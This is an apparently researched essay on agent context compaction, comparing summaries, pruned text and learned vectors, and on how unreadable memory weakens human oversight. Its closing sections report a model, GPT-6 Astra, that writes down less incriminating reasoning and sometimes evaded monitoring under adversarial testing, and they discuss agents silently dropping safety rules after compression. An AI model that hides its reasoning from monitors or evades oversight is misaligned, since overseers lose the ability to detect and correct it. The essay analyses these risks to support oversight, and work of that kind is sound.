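The theory covers a single compaction. In a long session, each new summary builds on the last, so anything an earlier summary left out is missing from all later ones. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that a single compaction is therefore the most favourable case. Their theory does not establish how quickly errors accumulate.

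If each compaction had a 95 percent chance of preserving a given fact, independently of the others, the fact would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten compactions. In practice, a fact that survives one compaction may be more likely to survive the next.

Harnesses handle old summaries in different ways. Pi gives the old summary to the model, which can revise it. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing AI models, the summariser covers only what has happened since the last summary, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. An old summary left unchanged can't lose further facts, but it keeps taking up space after it has become outdated.

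The experimental evidence on repeated compaction is mixed. Satish and colleagues compared limits for starting compaction on 25 of the bugs. Raising the limit from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens reduced compactions from 4.85 to 1.15 per attempt, averaged over several methods. With free-form summaries, the success rate rose from 50.7 to 62.7 percent. But the higher limit also left the agent with more of the original text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated compaction. In the longest session that Busch and colleagues ran, Claude Code compacted five times and their own harness eleven times, and neither lost a planted fact. Codex nevertheless shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

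### Letting the model decide when to compact

A harness that compacts at a fixed point does so regardless of what the task requires. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research task in which a scheduled summary omitted four facts that the model had already verified, so the model had to guess. If the model decided when to compact, it could wait until it had finished with a document.

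In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. In the ordinary setting, the harness summarised the history when the context was 80 percent full and kept the ten latest events. In the other, the model could replace any stretch of its history with its own summary and retrieve the originals from an archive. The researchers showed the model how full its context was and advised it to wait until 85 percent before summarising.

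One test had 90 questions about US government finances that required searching a large collection of documents. With a context of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21 percent correctly when the harness controlled compaction and 56 percent when the model did. Kimi K3 improved only from 41 to 43 percent at the same size, but it processed 41 percent fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with small contexts when it controlled compaction itself. The differences shrank as the context grew.

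GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the summaries in both cases, so the increase from 21 to 56 percent doesn't show that it writes better summaries when the harness isn't in charge. The higher score came when the model could choose what to replace and when, and could undo a mistake. After 19 percent of its compactions, it went back to the archive for something it had removed. The small context was also a hard limit. If a request exceeded it, the harness deleted the oldest events, and after three failures the answer counted as wrong. Devoto and colleagues note that this can affect the scores.

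Models need guidance about when to compact their context. Without advice to wait, Kimi K3 typically first compacted a 128,000-token context when it was only 29 percent full, compared with 84 percent with the advice. In contexts of that size and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the advice than with automatic compaction.

The instructions may also explain why two studies conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4 percent of the tasks that Devoto and colleagues set, but three or four times in each mixed session that Busch and colleagues ran. Busch and colleagues had told it to compact whenever it finished a substantial piece of work, without mentioning a percentage. Opus was as successful in their harness as in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, and cost 34 percent less. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote much longer summaries and cost 16 percent more in their harness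 than in Codex. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never replaced their history with a summary.

### Whether a readable summary is faithful

Checking a summary against the transcript takes work, even though people can read both. A summary that omits a caveat reads as smoothly as one that includes it, so a reader has to go through the source to find the omission. In the financial tests, the source was about 24 times as long as the summary.

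A summary that has replaced the session is faithful in the sense that the model works from the same words a person can read. If neither the summary nor any other text in the context mentions a failing test, the model can't be relying on that result unless it runs the test again.

It is harder to tell from the summary what the model will do with the information. In one run of the experiment with web addresses, the summary described the kinds of address on the list. According to the summary, the model would judge an address by whether it looked similar to these, and a typical address had a meaningful chance of being on the list. But the model then answered "no" to nearly everything, including 97 percent of the addresses that had been on the list.

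*State over Tokens*, a paper from December 2025, offers a general reason for such mismatches. The text that a reasoning model writes before it answers is the only record it keeps from one step of generation to the next, so this text serves as the stored state of a computation. People tend to read it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but a state only has to let the computation continue correctly, and it can do that without being a true explanation. Similarly, the figures someone jots down during long division let them continue but don't show why each step is valid, and another person might use the same figures differently.

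A compaction summary fits this description well, since its purpose is to let the work continue. But the argument shows only that a useful text can be unfaithful, not how often this happens. The ordinary meaning of a summary also seems to matter. Earendil points out that a user can switch to another model in the middle of a session and continue from the same summary, which would hardly work if the words had a private meaning for the model that wrote them. Researchers could test this more directly by paraphrasing summaries and checking whether the agent still behaves the same way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with descriptions of activations.

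After a compaction, the server normally has to process the retained turns again. Devoto and colleagues instead reused the old keys and values for these turns, which reduced prefill computation by 4 to 15 percent without a measurable loss of accuracy. But the model had computed these keys and values while the deleted text was still in its context, so they may contain information from it. If so, a person reading the shortened context would not see everything that can influence the answer. Devoto and colleagues did not test for such traces.

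### Text that people cannot read

Text can also remain useful to a model when people can no longer read it easily. LLMLingua-2 is a program that deletes words it rates as unimportant, mostly small ones such as articles and prepositions. The result can be as ambiguous as the pruned sentence about the bridge budget. Yao and colleagues found that the reader model did better on later questions with this kind of text than with fluent summaries of the same length, by 1.3 and 4.5 points for the two summarisers. Pruned text retained 48 percent of the meaningful words in the relevant passages, compared with 26 percent for whole sentences chosen at random.

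This advantage depends on the material. When Lee and colleagues used similar programs to cut financial reports to 4 percent of their length, 43 to 50 percent of the judgements changed, far more than changed with summaries. On recordings of customer-service agents, Yao and colleagues found that LLMLingua-2 was not clearly better than random deletion, because the later steps needed exact order and product numbers.

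The mathematics of Tirmazi and colleagues allows a more extreme case, because a summary can be any string of symbols. The shortest code for 1,000 software packages would be about 580 tokens with no apparent meaning, while a list of their names would be longer but readable. Most people also could not read a Bloom filter written into the context, although it consists of ordinary characters. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving a model such a data structure with instructions for decoding it, but leave open whether a language model could follow the instructions reliably.

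## Whether readability must be paid for in performance

A Bloom filter can hold more than prose in the same number of tokens because it doesn't have to be readable. Learned context vectors are even less restricted because they don't have to be tokens. Requiring readable context therefore seems to mean accepting worse answers. A simple argument for this is valid, but it doesn't show how much worse. Only a few experiments compare vectors and text directly, and their results conflict.

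### The argument for a trade-off

The argument has four premises:

1. An answering model replaces every token of its input with an embedding and works only with embeddings from then on.
2. A text of k tokens is therefore one particular sequence of k vectors, all of them from the embedding table.
3. Most sequences of k vectors match no text. A table with 150,000 entries offers 150,000 choices for each position, while a list of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible settings.
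4. Most strings of tokens are not readable, so readable texts are a small part of all token strings.

Let the score of a sequence be how well the model answers later questions when it receives that sequence in place of the document. Then, for any length k:

best score of any k vectors ≥ best score of any k tokens ≥ best score of any readable text of k tokens

This holds because each set contains the next one. If a summary outperforms some vectors, then better vectors must exist, such as the embeddings of the summary's tokens.

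### What the argument leaves open

The three scores can be equal. If people will only ever ask whether the committee approved the bridge budget, the single word "no" is enough for a perfect score, and no vector can improve on it. A gap appears only when a readable text of the permitted length can't convey everything needed to answer the questions.

In some cases, the performance gap between learned vectors and readable text of the same length must be large. Li and colleagues tested their system on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and compressed each problem by a factor of 16, so that a 96-token problem became six vectors. Their model solved 81 percent of the problems, compared with 93 percent for the original model with the full text. Nobody could state all the quantities and relations in such a problem in six readable words. But there is little reason to compress a text that short.

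The argument also concerns the best possible vectors and text, which nobody has. In practice, a compressor produces one set of vectors in a single pass and a summariser writes one text, and either could be closer to its optimum. Trained compressors use only a small part of the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues found by searching, so a good summary could well beat the vectors a compressor produces.

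Finally, the argument assumes equal length. That is the right comparison for the answering model's cache and computation, where a vector costs as much as a token. If the limit is storage space, text is better, because a vector takes up more bytes than the text it replaces. If the limit is preparation time, vectors are better, because a model has to write a summary token by token. Someone with room to spare can also make up for the disadvantage of text by using more of it, so the price of readability can be expressed as a length:

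price of readability = tokens of readable text needed for a given score / vectors needed for the same score

For the best text and the best vectors, this ratio is at least 1. Two earlier results give a rough estimate of it for trained compressors. In experiments by Chevalier and colleagues, 150 vectors improved predictions about as much as 512 tokens of ordinary text, or 3.4 tokens per vector. Deng and colleagues could recover the wording of about three tokens from each gist token. The true ratio could be lower, because a carefully written text might need fewer tokens, or higher, because a better compressor might need fewer vectors.

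### The same problem as a limit on information

*What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey from July 2026, states the problem in a form that covers text, vectors and caches alike. A compressor C turns the history X into something smaller. The model M then uses the result to answer a question Q, whose correct answer is Y. The best compressor solves:

minimise the average of loss( M(C(X), Q), Y ), subject to size(C(X)) ≤ B

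Information theorists call this a rate–distortion problem, where the rate is the size and the distortion is the loss in quality. B can be measured in tokens, bytes or another scarce resource. Requiring readability adds the condition that C(X) must be text people can read. As before, an extra condition can raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

If B is measured in bits, there is also a lower limit on errors:

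share of wrong answers ≥ ( uncertainty about Y given Q − B − 1 ) / log₂(number of possible answers)

Suppose the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely codes, so the uncertainty is 10 bits. If the compressed context holds only 4 bits, at least half of the answers must be wrong, because (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.5.

The limit is the same for text and vectors that hold the same number of bits. Readable text is at a disadvantage because it fits fewer bits into each position. Prose uses far fewer than the 17 or so bits a token can hold. The book excerpts Kuratov and colleagues used average about 3 bits per token. A terse summary is probably denser than a novel, but it still needs grammar and familiar words.

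The survey also estimates how much more a compressor must store when it doesn't know the question. Its estimate, the uncertainty about the question, seems too low. Suppose the history contains 1,024 independent yes-or-no facts and someone will ask about one of them. A compressor that knows which one has to store only one bit, while a compressor that doesn't know needs 1,024 bits to be right every time, even though the uncertainty about the question is only 10 bits.

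When the question is known before compression, a few words may be enough, and readable text then loses little performance. When the question is unknown and the source is full of unrelated details, each position has to hold as much information as possible, so vectors should have their greatest advantage.

### A direct comparison on conversations

*LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors, summaries and full text with the same answering models. It used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Each question came with only the conversations needed to answer it, so the model didn't have to search for them.

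The compressor is small. It runs the text through a copy of the answering model's two lowest layers, multiplies the result by a matrix, combines the product with the tokens' embeddings and averages neighbouring positions. Only the matrix is trained, on general conversations, and the answering model stays unchanged.

In the main version, the compressor treats the two speakers differently. The user's words enter the model as ordinary token embeddings. The compressor averages only the assistant's words, in groups of 8, 16 or 32. With Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, the results were:

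| What the model receives | Compression ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 1 | 49.0% |
| User's words unchanged, assistant's in groups of 8 | 4.6 | 47.6% |
| User's words unchanged, assistant's in groups of 32 | 7.7 | 50.4% |
| Both speakers' words averaged | 4 to 16 | 6–12% |
| ICAE vectors | 4.1 | 45.2% |
| ICAE vectors | 9.0 | 31.8% |
| ICAE vectors | 17.3 | 17.4% |
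| Text summary | 12.1 | 18.4% |

The difference between 50.4 and 49.0 percent is seven questions, which is smaller than the variation of about 2.4 points between training runs. Compression evidently did no harm here, but it didn't clearly help either.

The 32-point lead over the summary is weaker evidence for vectors than it looks, because it depends on leaving the user's words as text. When the compressor averaged those words as well, the model did worse than with the summary. The user's words make up about a tenth of the conversations, since removing everything the assistant said gives a compression ratio of 9.6. In the successful version, which has a ratio of 7.7, they fill about four-fifths of the positions, and a person could read all of them.

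The vectors still contribute a lot. With the user's words alone, the model answered 21.7 percent of the questions correctly. Adding the assistant's words as plain averages of their embeddings raised this to 32.5 percent, and using the trained compressor instead raised it to 47.6 percent. The first score is surprisingly low, since Xu and colleagues found that most of the answers are in the user's words. The model may have trouble with one-sided conversations, in which case some of the gain comes from restoring the other side and not from any facts it contains.

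### Why the summaries did so badly

The summaries were about a third shorter than the successful compressed version. ICAE is a fairer comparison because it uses only vectors. Linear interpolation between its scores at compression ratios of 9.0 and 17.3 gives about 26 percent at the length of the summaries. By this estimate, vectors lead summaries by about 8 points at equal length, rather than 32.

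The summariser had reasonable instructions, which were to write a dense, terse account of every concrete fact that either speaker had stated about themselves, including names, dates, preferences and numbers. But Qwen2.5-7B answered only 30 percent of the questions about a single fact the user had stated when it was given the summary, compared with 95 percent when it was given the full conversations. With the summary, it answered fewer than 2 percent of the questions about times or about several conversations. The summariser must have left out many of the facts it had been told to include.

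A better model might have kept more of them. Each answering model seems to have written its own summaries, since their length differs between models, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. With summaries of about the same length, Qwen3-8B answered 34.8 percent of the questions correctly, nearly twice as many as Qwen2.5-7B. This could be because Qwen3-8B writes better summaries or uses them better.

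A fairer test would also have the summary system quote the user exactly and summarise only what the assistant said. The whole context would then be readable, and the results don't show whether this system would perform worse than the one with vectors.

### Documents and higher ratios

Most documents have no division into speakers that shows which words to keep. For questions about long documents, Xu and colleagues therefore averaged all tokens in groups of the same size. They trained one set of compressors on questions from the same collections as the test and another on questions about conversations. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

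| Answering model and training questions | Full text | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, same collections | 43.8 | 49.1 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversations | 43.8 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, same collections | 47.9 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversations | 47.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 30.3 |

At a compression ratio of 4, the compressed versions score higher than the full text, although the vectors can't contain any facts that the text lacks. The compressor probably also learned to show the model what kind of answer the test requires, as the constant vectors did in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, while the model with the full text didn't have this help.

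Text summaries with compression ratios between 14 and 20 scored lowest with every answering model. They were about as long as the vectors at a ratio of 16, so this result is better evidence for an advantage of vectors at equal length than the test on conversations. But the compressors, unlike the summariser, had been trained on questions.

As the compression ratio rose, the model more often wrote that a question was unanswerable, returned nothing, repeated itself or wrapped its answer in computer code. These failures are easy to notice, but other answers looked normal and were wrong. For example, the correct answer to one question was that a person was a guest in the Mulvilles' home, but at a ratio of 8 the model wrote "Homeless". With a text summary, a reader could have checked whether the Mulvilles were mentioned.

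### Other comparisons

Vectors do not consistently do better in other studies. *SARA* (Jin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on five question-answering datasets, limiting each method to 512 tokens. ICAE averaged an F1 score of 39.5. LLMLingua, which deletes predictable words without considering the question, averaged 46.5 and beat ICAE on all five datasets. With 1,024 tokens, ICAE averaged 42.5 and LLMLingua 50.4. LLMLingua's readable fragments did better than ICAE's vectors at equal length, although ICAE is one of the older compressors.

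Łajewska and colleagues also got more accurate summaries from pruned papers than from single xRAG vectors. However, the pruned papers had an advantage because they took up far more than one position.

Li and colleagues, whose compressors are among the strongest, left summaries and pruned text out of their main comparison because, they say, such methods generally do worse. Their results therefore don't show how large the gap is between a well-trained compressor and a summary by a strong model. Without that comparison, a low score for a weak summariser or an old compressor is weak evidence of how much readability itself reduces performance.

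### Rewarding prompts for being readable

In 2025, Patel and colleagues tested the trade-off in another way, by adding a reward for readability to two existing methods that search for prompts made of real tokens. PEZ adjusts vectors but replaces them with the nearest tokens whenever it measures how well they work. RLPrompt trains a network to choose tokens by trial and error.

In experiments with small GPT-2 models, prompts that scored better on readability did worse at the task. Patel and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental. The subset argument implies a trade-off in the same direction, since a search with two goals should not do better on one of them than a search for that goal alone.

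The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because even nonsense could get a good readability score. The experiment therefore measures how much performance falls when this score is raised, which could differ from how much it would fall if people had to understand the prompt. It also compares more and less readable strings of tokens, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using tokens instead of vectors.

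The decoy texts of Khashabi and colleagues suggest that vectors can be given a readable label with little loss of performance, but the performance still came from the vectors. Matching it with the words themselves is a much stricter requirement, and it is the one that matters if a person wants to know what the model is working from.

### Vectors with the original within reach

A system can use both readable text and learned vectors. *What to Keep, What to Forget* argues that a method's ability to recover what it discarded often matters more than how cleverly it chose what to keep. Li and colleagues gave an agent this ability through a tool called "expand".

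The system divides a text into segments of 1,024 tokens and turns each segment into 64 vectors, labeled with the segment's number. The model receives all the vectors at once. If it needs the exact wording of a segment, it calls a tool with that segment's number, and the tool adds the original text to the context.

Li and colleagues intend this for cases where a keyword search would fail. In their example, a user reports a bug in the "dashboard login flow" of a large program. The bug is in a module that checks permissions and doesn't contain the words "dashboard" or "login". A model with a rough picture of the whole program might still notice the connection and open the right file.

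They tested the tool on eight RULER tasks that require finding specific items in a long text. The figures for the full text come from a separate run of the original model with more questions:

| Length of text | Vectors only | Vectors and expand tool | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 80.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 75.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 69.6% | 95.1% | 99.0% |

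The gains were largest on the task with long random identifiers, where the score at 16,000 tokens rose from 26 to 86 percent.

However, the model could call the tool up to 16 times for the two shorter lengths and 32 times for the longest. These texts have only about 4, 8 and 16 segments, so the model could have reopened the entire text. High scores therefore don't show that the vectors told it where to look. The saving also shrinks with every segment it opens. For a text of 16,384 tokens and n opened segments:

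compression ratio = 16,384 / (1,024 + 1,024 × n) = 16 / (1 + n)

One segment reduces the compression ratio to 8, and three reduce it to 4. With fifteen segments, the context is as long as the original text. A more informative test would limit the model to a few segments of a much longer text.

A person can read the passages the tool opens, and a record of its calls shows which ones the model looked up. The vectors themselves are no easier to decode. The model can also answer from the vectors alone, in which case the tool gives the person nothing to read.

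The same tool would work with a readable summary. In experiments by Devoto and colleagues, models could already retrieve the originals of text they had summarised. This should reduce the performance lost by using readable summaries, because a detail missing from a summary can still be recovered. Retrieval only helps if something in the summary prompts the model to look for the detail, though, and vectors may be better at giving such hints about a large text. Comparing summaries and vectors with the same number of positions and the same limit on retrieval would test this.

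### Text for some passages and vectors for the rest

SARA instead divides the context by importance. It is meant for systems that answer questions using search. The highest-ranked passages stay in the context as text, and the others become vectors, one for each short chunk. Jin and colleagues want the text to preserve names and numbers, which vectors tend to lose. But SARA ranks passages by how relevant they are to the question and how much they add to those already chosen, not by whether they contain names or numbers, so an important number in a low-ranked passage still ends up in a vector.

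To make the vectors usable, Jin and colleagues first trained the system to reproduce single chunks from their vectors, then whole passages from several vectors. After that, they fine-tuned the answering model on questions with both kinds of context.

With 512 tokens, SARA averaged an F1 score of 59.9 on the five datasets, while LongLLMLingua, a version of LLMLingua that takes the question into account, averaged 47.6. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were 61.2 and 53.0. SARA's lead fell from 12.3 to 8.2 points, as one would expect if vectors help most when space is short.

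Not all of this lead comes from the vectors. The answering model had trained on questions from all five datasets. On HotpotQA, the best version of SARA scored 84.2, while a system that put the retrieved passages into the prompt scored 48.6. Compression can't explain such a large gain over full text, so much of it probably comes from fine-tuning and a better choice of passages. SARA's advantage was also much smaller on a measure of whether the source supported the answers. There it led LongLLMLingua by 2.2 points on questions about scientific papers, and the next-best system, LLMLingua, by 2.4 on long stories and articles.

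These designs restore different properties, and mostly for only part of the context:

| Design | Legible | Recoverable | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with the expand tool | Opened passages | The source, from storage | Opened passages | Opened passages |
| SARA | Top-ranked passages | Vectors in part, through a trained decoder | Top-ranked passages | Top-ranked passages |
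| LatentPress with the user's words kept | User's words | User's words | User's words | User's words |
| Summary with an archive | Everything in the context | The source, from storage | The whole summary | Yes, against the archive |

"Faithful" here means that the words are part of what the model receives. In the first three designs, the model also receives vectors. A person can confirm that an answer is right if the readable part supports it, but otherwise can't tell whether the answer came from the vectors, the model's general knowledge or a mistake.

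## What people lose when they cannot read a model's memory

An agent's answer may have come from vectors that people cannot read. Whether this matters depends on what they would have done with readable text. An agent's memory is whatever it keeps from earlier work and uses later, including compacted context. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memory made of discrete units such as text, memory in a model's parameters, and latent memory, which includes KV caches and learned vectors. People can open, search and change a text memory, and several ordinary tasks depend on this.

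### What people do with readable memory

When an agent gives a wrong answer, its developers need to know whether it failed to store the relevant fact or failed to retrieve it. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for several systems, including Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and stores them as text. Agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback, that came up only indirectly. A language model then tried to reconstruct these characteristics from the agent's memory.

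The model recovered 66 percent of the characteristics that users had revealed when it could read Mem0's whole memory, but only 48 percent when it could read just the five entries that Mem0's own search returned for each characteristic. Many failures therefore came from the search, which developers could work on. Even with a system that stored every conversation word for word, the model recovered only 67 percent, so it must often have missed evidence that was in the memory. Developers could check this too, by reading the entries themselves.

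Correcting a false entry is just as simple when the memory is text. Gou warns that writing something to memory can make an error permanent. Suppose an agent has wrongly recorded that the committee approved the bridge budget in March. If the record is text, anyone who notices can replace the sentence, and the model will receive the corrected version with its next request. If the record is stored as vectors, the user can add a correction as ordinary text, but the model then receives two conflicting accounts. The user can compress the committee's minutes again only if they are still available, and if the compressor introduced the mistake, it will probably do so again.

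Deleting personal data is harder because every copy must be removed. If a patient asks a clinic to remove a diagnosis from an assistant's text memory, staff can search for the diagnosis and for anything that implies it, such as the name of a drug. If the memory is stored as vectors, they would have to discard every vector that could contain the diagnosis and compress the edited record again. The number of vectors affected depends on the compressor. Latent Context Language Models process each window of 1,024 tokens separately, so at a compression ratio of 16, a diagnosis that occurs in one window can affect only that window's 64 vectors. In an AutoCompressor, each segment's vectors also depend on those of earlier segments, so the clinic would have to recompress everything from the diagnosis onwards. According to Gou, the main difficulties in making a system forget are verifying deletion and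 tracking everything derived from the deleted data.

People also read an agent's memory to check whether it has lost an instruction. In the CompressAgent experiment, Vaughan (*Control Under Compression*, 2026) compressed the instructions, tool descriptions and rules that govern what an agent may do. When the compression was poor, agents failed to call tools at all or dropped safety policies without any sign. A developer can compare compressed text with the original rules before the agent starts work, but if the instructions are compressed into vectors, the developer may not find out that a rule is missing until the agent breaks it.

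### OpenAI's compaction item

OpenAI's Codex, a widely used product, already keeps part of its memory in a form that its users can't read. It originally compacted sessions into ordinary text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the user typed a command, the model received the conversation with instructions to summarise it, and the summary became the new input. Codex now sends the conversation to a special service, which returns a shorter list of items, including a compaction item that reaches the user only in encrypted form.

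According to OpenAI's developer reference, the list contains all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. The forum discussion *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which said that this item replaces the assistant's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its encrypted reasoning. A person can therefore read the user's requests, but not what the agent has retained of its own work. OpenClaw, a program that can run agents through Codex, records when a compaction starts and how it ends, but its documentation says it cannot show a readable summary or a list of the entries that Codex kept.

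OpenAI's current guide describes the compaction item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable" and tells developers to pass the compacted context on unchanged. A developer who suspects a mistake can add a message but can't correct the item. If a developer gives the model a new tool during a session, automatic compaction saves the tool's description in the item, but compaction that the developer requests explicitly does not, so the developer has to supply the tool again. Developers have to trust the guide on this because they can't see the difference by looking at the item.

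### Encrypted text and unreadable vectors

Encryption and learned vectors can both make memory unreadable, but for different reasons. If OpenAI encrypts a written summary, anyone with the key can recover every word. Decrypting vectors would recover only the numbers, and the reader would still face all the problems of turning them back into language.

The documentation doesn't make clear whether the compaction item contains text or learned vectors. The current guide repeatedly calls the result a summary, and HexDocs' *ExOpenAI.Components.CompactionSummaryItemParam*, which documents an unofficial client for OpenAI's service, describes the field as the encrypted content of a "compaction summary". But a summary isn't necessarily text, since researchers also call learned vectors "summary vectors". The earlier documentation and the article about Codex both said that the item preserves the model's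 "latent understanding". Researchers often use "latent" for vectors, but here it could loosely mean that the model can continue as if it remembered.

An example in OpenAI's reference lists 438 output tokens for one compaction, including 64 for reasoning. This is consistent with a model writing a summary token by token, though a service could also charge for vectors in tokens. gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) describes, second-hand, an outsider's test that suggested a written summary but couldn't rule out additional content. Text seems more likely than vectors on this evidence, but only OpenAI can say for certain.

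The immediate effect on the user is the same whether the compaction item contains a written summary or vectors, but the possible remedies differ. OpenAI could show users a written summary whenever it chose to. The same remedy has been requested for another part of Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives to its subagents. Vaughan (2026), in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, notes that a company's own records now show that an agent delegated a task but not what the task was. The fix proposed in a bug report is for OpenAI to store a readable copy of the instructions next to the encrypted one. This would show what the task was, because the instructions are text. If the compaction item contains vectors, there may be no readable copy to provide.

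Encryption also has a legitimate use for customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data. These customers keep the encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI keeps the key and decrypts the reasoning when they send it back. OpenAI says compaction is also compatible with not storing customers' data. If it handles the keys for compaction the same way, an investigator would need both the customer's copy and OpenAI's key to find out what an agent had remembered.

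### The argument from oversight

So far, the reader of a memory has been someone who wants the agent to work properly. Others read an agent's text to find out whether it is doing something it should not. The case for keeping memory readable for them rests on three premises:

1. Overseers rely on readable text to notice misbehaviour that they might miss by watching actions alone.
2. An agent's memory carries content that shapes its later actions.
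3. No tool yet reads learned vectors reliably.

If all three are true, replacing text memory with vectors hides from overseers some of what determines an agent's actions.

The evidence that overseers rely on text comes mostly from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this text often contains explicit plans to cheat or sabotage a task, so a monitoring program can flag or block the action. The paper adds that when a model only appears to have desirable goals, its reasoning often reveals this, so reading it could give an early warning even if the model has not yet done anything wrong.

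Within one pass through a standard language model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a model with 80 layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. To continue from a result in the top layer, the model has to write a token, whose embedding enters at the bottom on the next pass. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. People can usually follow this text because models learn from human writing, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that they can.

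A system that feeds vectors back into the model instead of tokens removes this constraint. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Compressing text that already exists is a milder change. When Li and colleagues compressed a model's solutions to mathematical problems, the model had already written every step as text, so a monitor could have read the steps before compression. After compression, a monitor can't see which of those steps the model can still use. The encoder might also add conclusions that the original text doesn't state.

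Few would dispute that memory shapes an agent's actions, since compaction is meant to let the agent continue its work. The claim about tools describes the present and could become false. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought that reading models' internals reliably would require further research breakthroughs. The verbalisers built since then still often get names and quantities wrong.

The conclusion is therefore well supported, but it doesn't establish the size of the loss. Korbak and colleagues make an argument about chains of thought and don't measure how many more violations a monitor would miss if an agent's memory consisted of vectors. A test could give the same agent a text memory and a vector memory, plant a reason to break a rule in each memory, and compare how often a monitor raises the alarm in time.

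### What developers say about readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture. Text can become less useful for monitoring even when it isn't replaced by something unreadable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

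OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A lower count is harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor, though OpenAI's other tests also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought a "core goal" and concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

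According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some outside experts were alarmed that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written tokens. They mainly feared that other companies would take the idea further until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, called for an industry-wide standard. A standard that covered only chains of thought might not cover memory, so a company could keep the reasoning readable but store its results as vectors.

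### Keeping the original log

A developer can answer much of this argument by keeping a complete record of each session. Vaughan (2026), in *Addressable Recall Compaction*, describes a design that stores every tool output unchanged under an eight-character identifier. After compaction, the agent's context includes these identifiers, which the agent can use to retrieve any original output it needs. The developer can read the same record to reconstruct what happened.

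A log shows what the agent encountered, but not what its compressed memory retained. Developers could test whether compression caused an action by running the same step several times each with the compressed memory and the full log. If the agent deletes a file only when it works from the compressed memory, compression probably caused the deletion, but developers still wouldn't know which missing or altered content led to it. The log may also be incomplete. In Codex, for example, the user's record contains the model's earlier reasoning only in encrypted form.

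Keeping everything also conflicts with deleting personal data. The design Vaughan describes never deletes anything during a task, so a patient's diagnosis would stay in the log even if the clinic removed it from the agent's working memory.

### Misleading text

Another objection is that people lose less than they think, because readable text can be wrong about what causes a model's behavior. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, that a model can reason harmfully while its chain of thought looks harmless, and that monitoring can create a false sense of safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility separately from whether the text contains the relevant reasoning.

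These limits are a good reason not to treat readable memory as a full account of an agent's motives. But vectors can leave out just as much, and people can't check them against the source. Even a false entry in a text memory is useful, because the model receives it as input and an investigator can correct it and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour without capturing all of a model's reasoning. The objection doesn't show how often readable memory misses what matters, or therefore how much other protection a developer needs.

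### Testing behaviour instead

Developers could also test what the agent does instead of reading its memory. In the forum discussion about compaction, one developer asked about information that was now only in the encrypted item and got a fully accurate answer. When developers know which facts and rules matter, such tests are easy to run and more direct than reading, because they show whether the model can use what it has stored.

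Success at ordinary tasks is a much poorer test. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents completed about 99.9 percent of tasks with or without memory, since most of what they needed was in the current conversation. Tests designed to require memory were more informative. When models had to fit their answers to a particular user's personality and habits, those with memory averaged 3.7 to 3.8 points on the three most relevant measures, while those without averaged 3.4.

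Rare situations are difficult to cover by testing. Suppose compaction has removed the rule that an agent must never delete backups, and the rule matters in one task out of every thousand. If the agent then always breaks it, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks reveal nothing is:

chance of missing the problem = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Reducing this to 5 percent takes about 3,000 tasks. A developer who thinks of the rule can test it with one well-chosen task, and a developer who can read the model's memory can search it for the rule.

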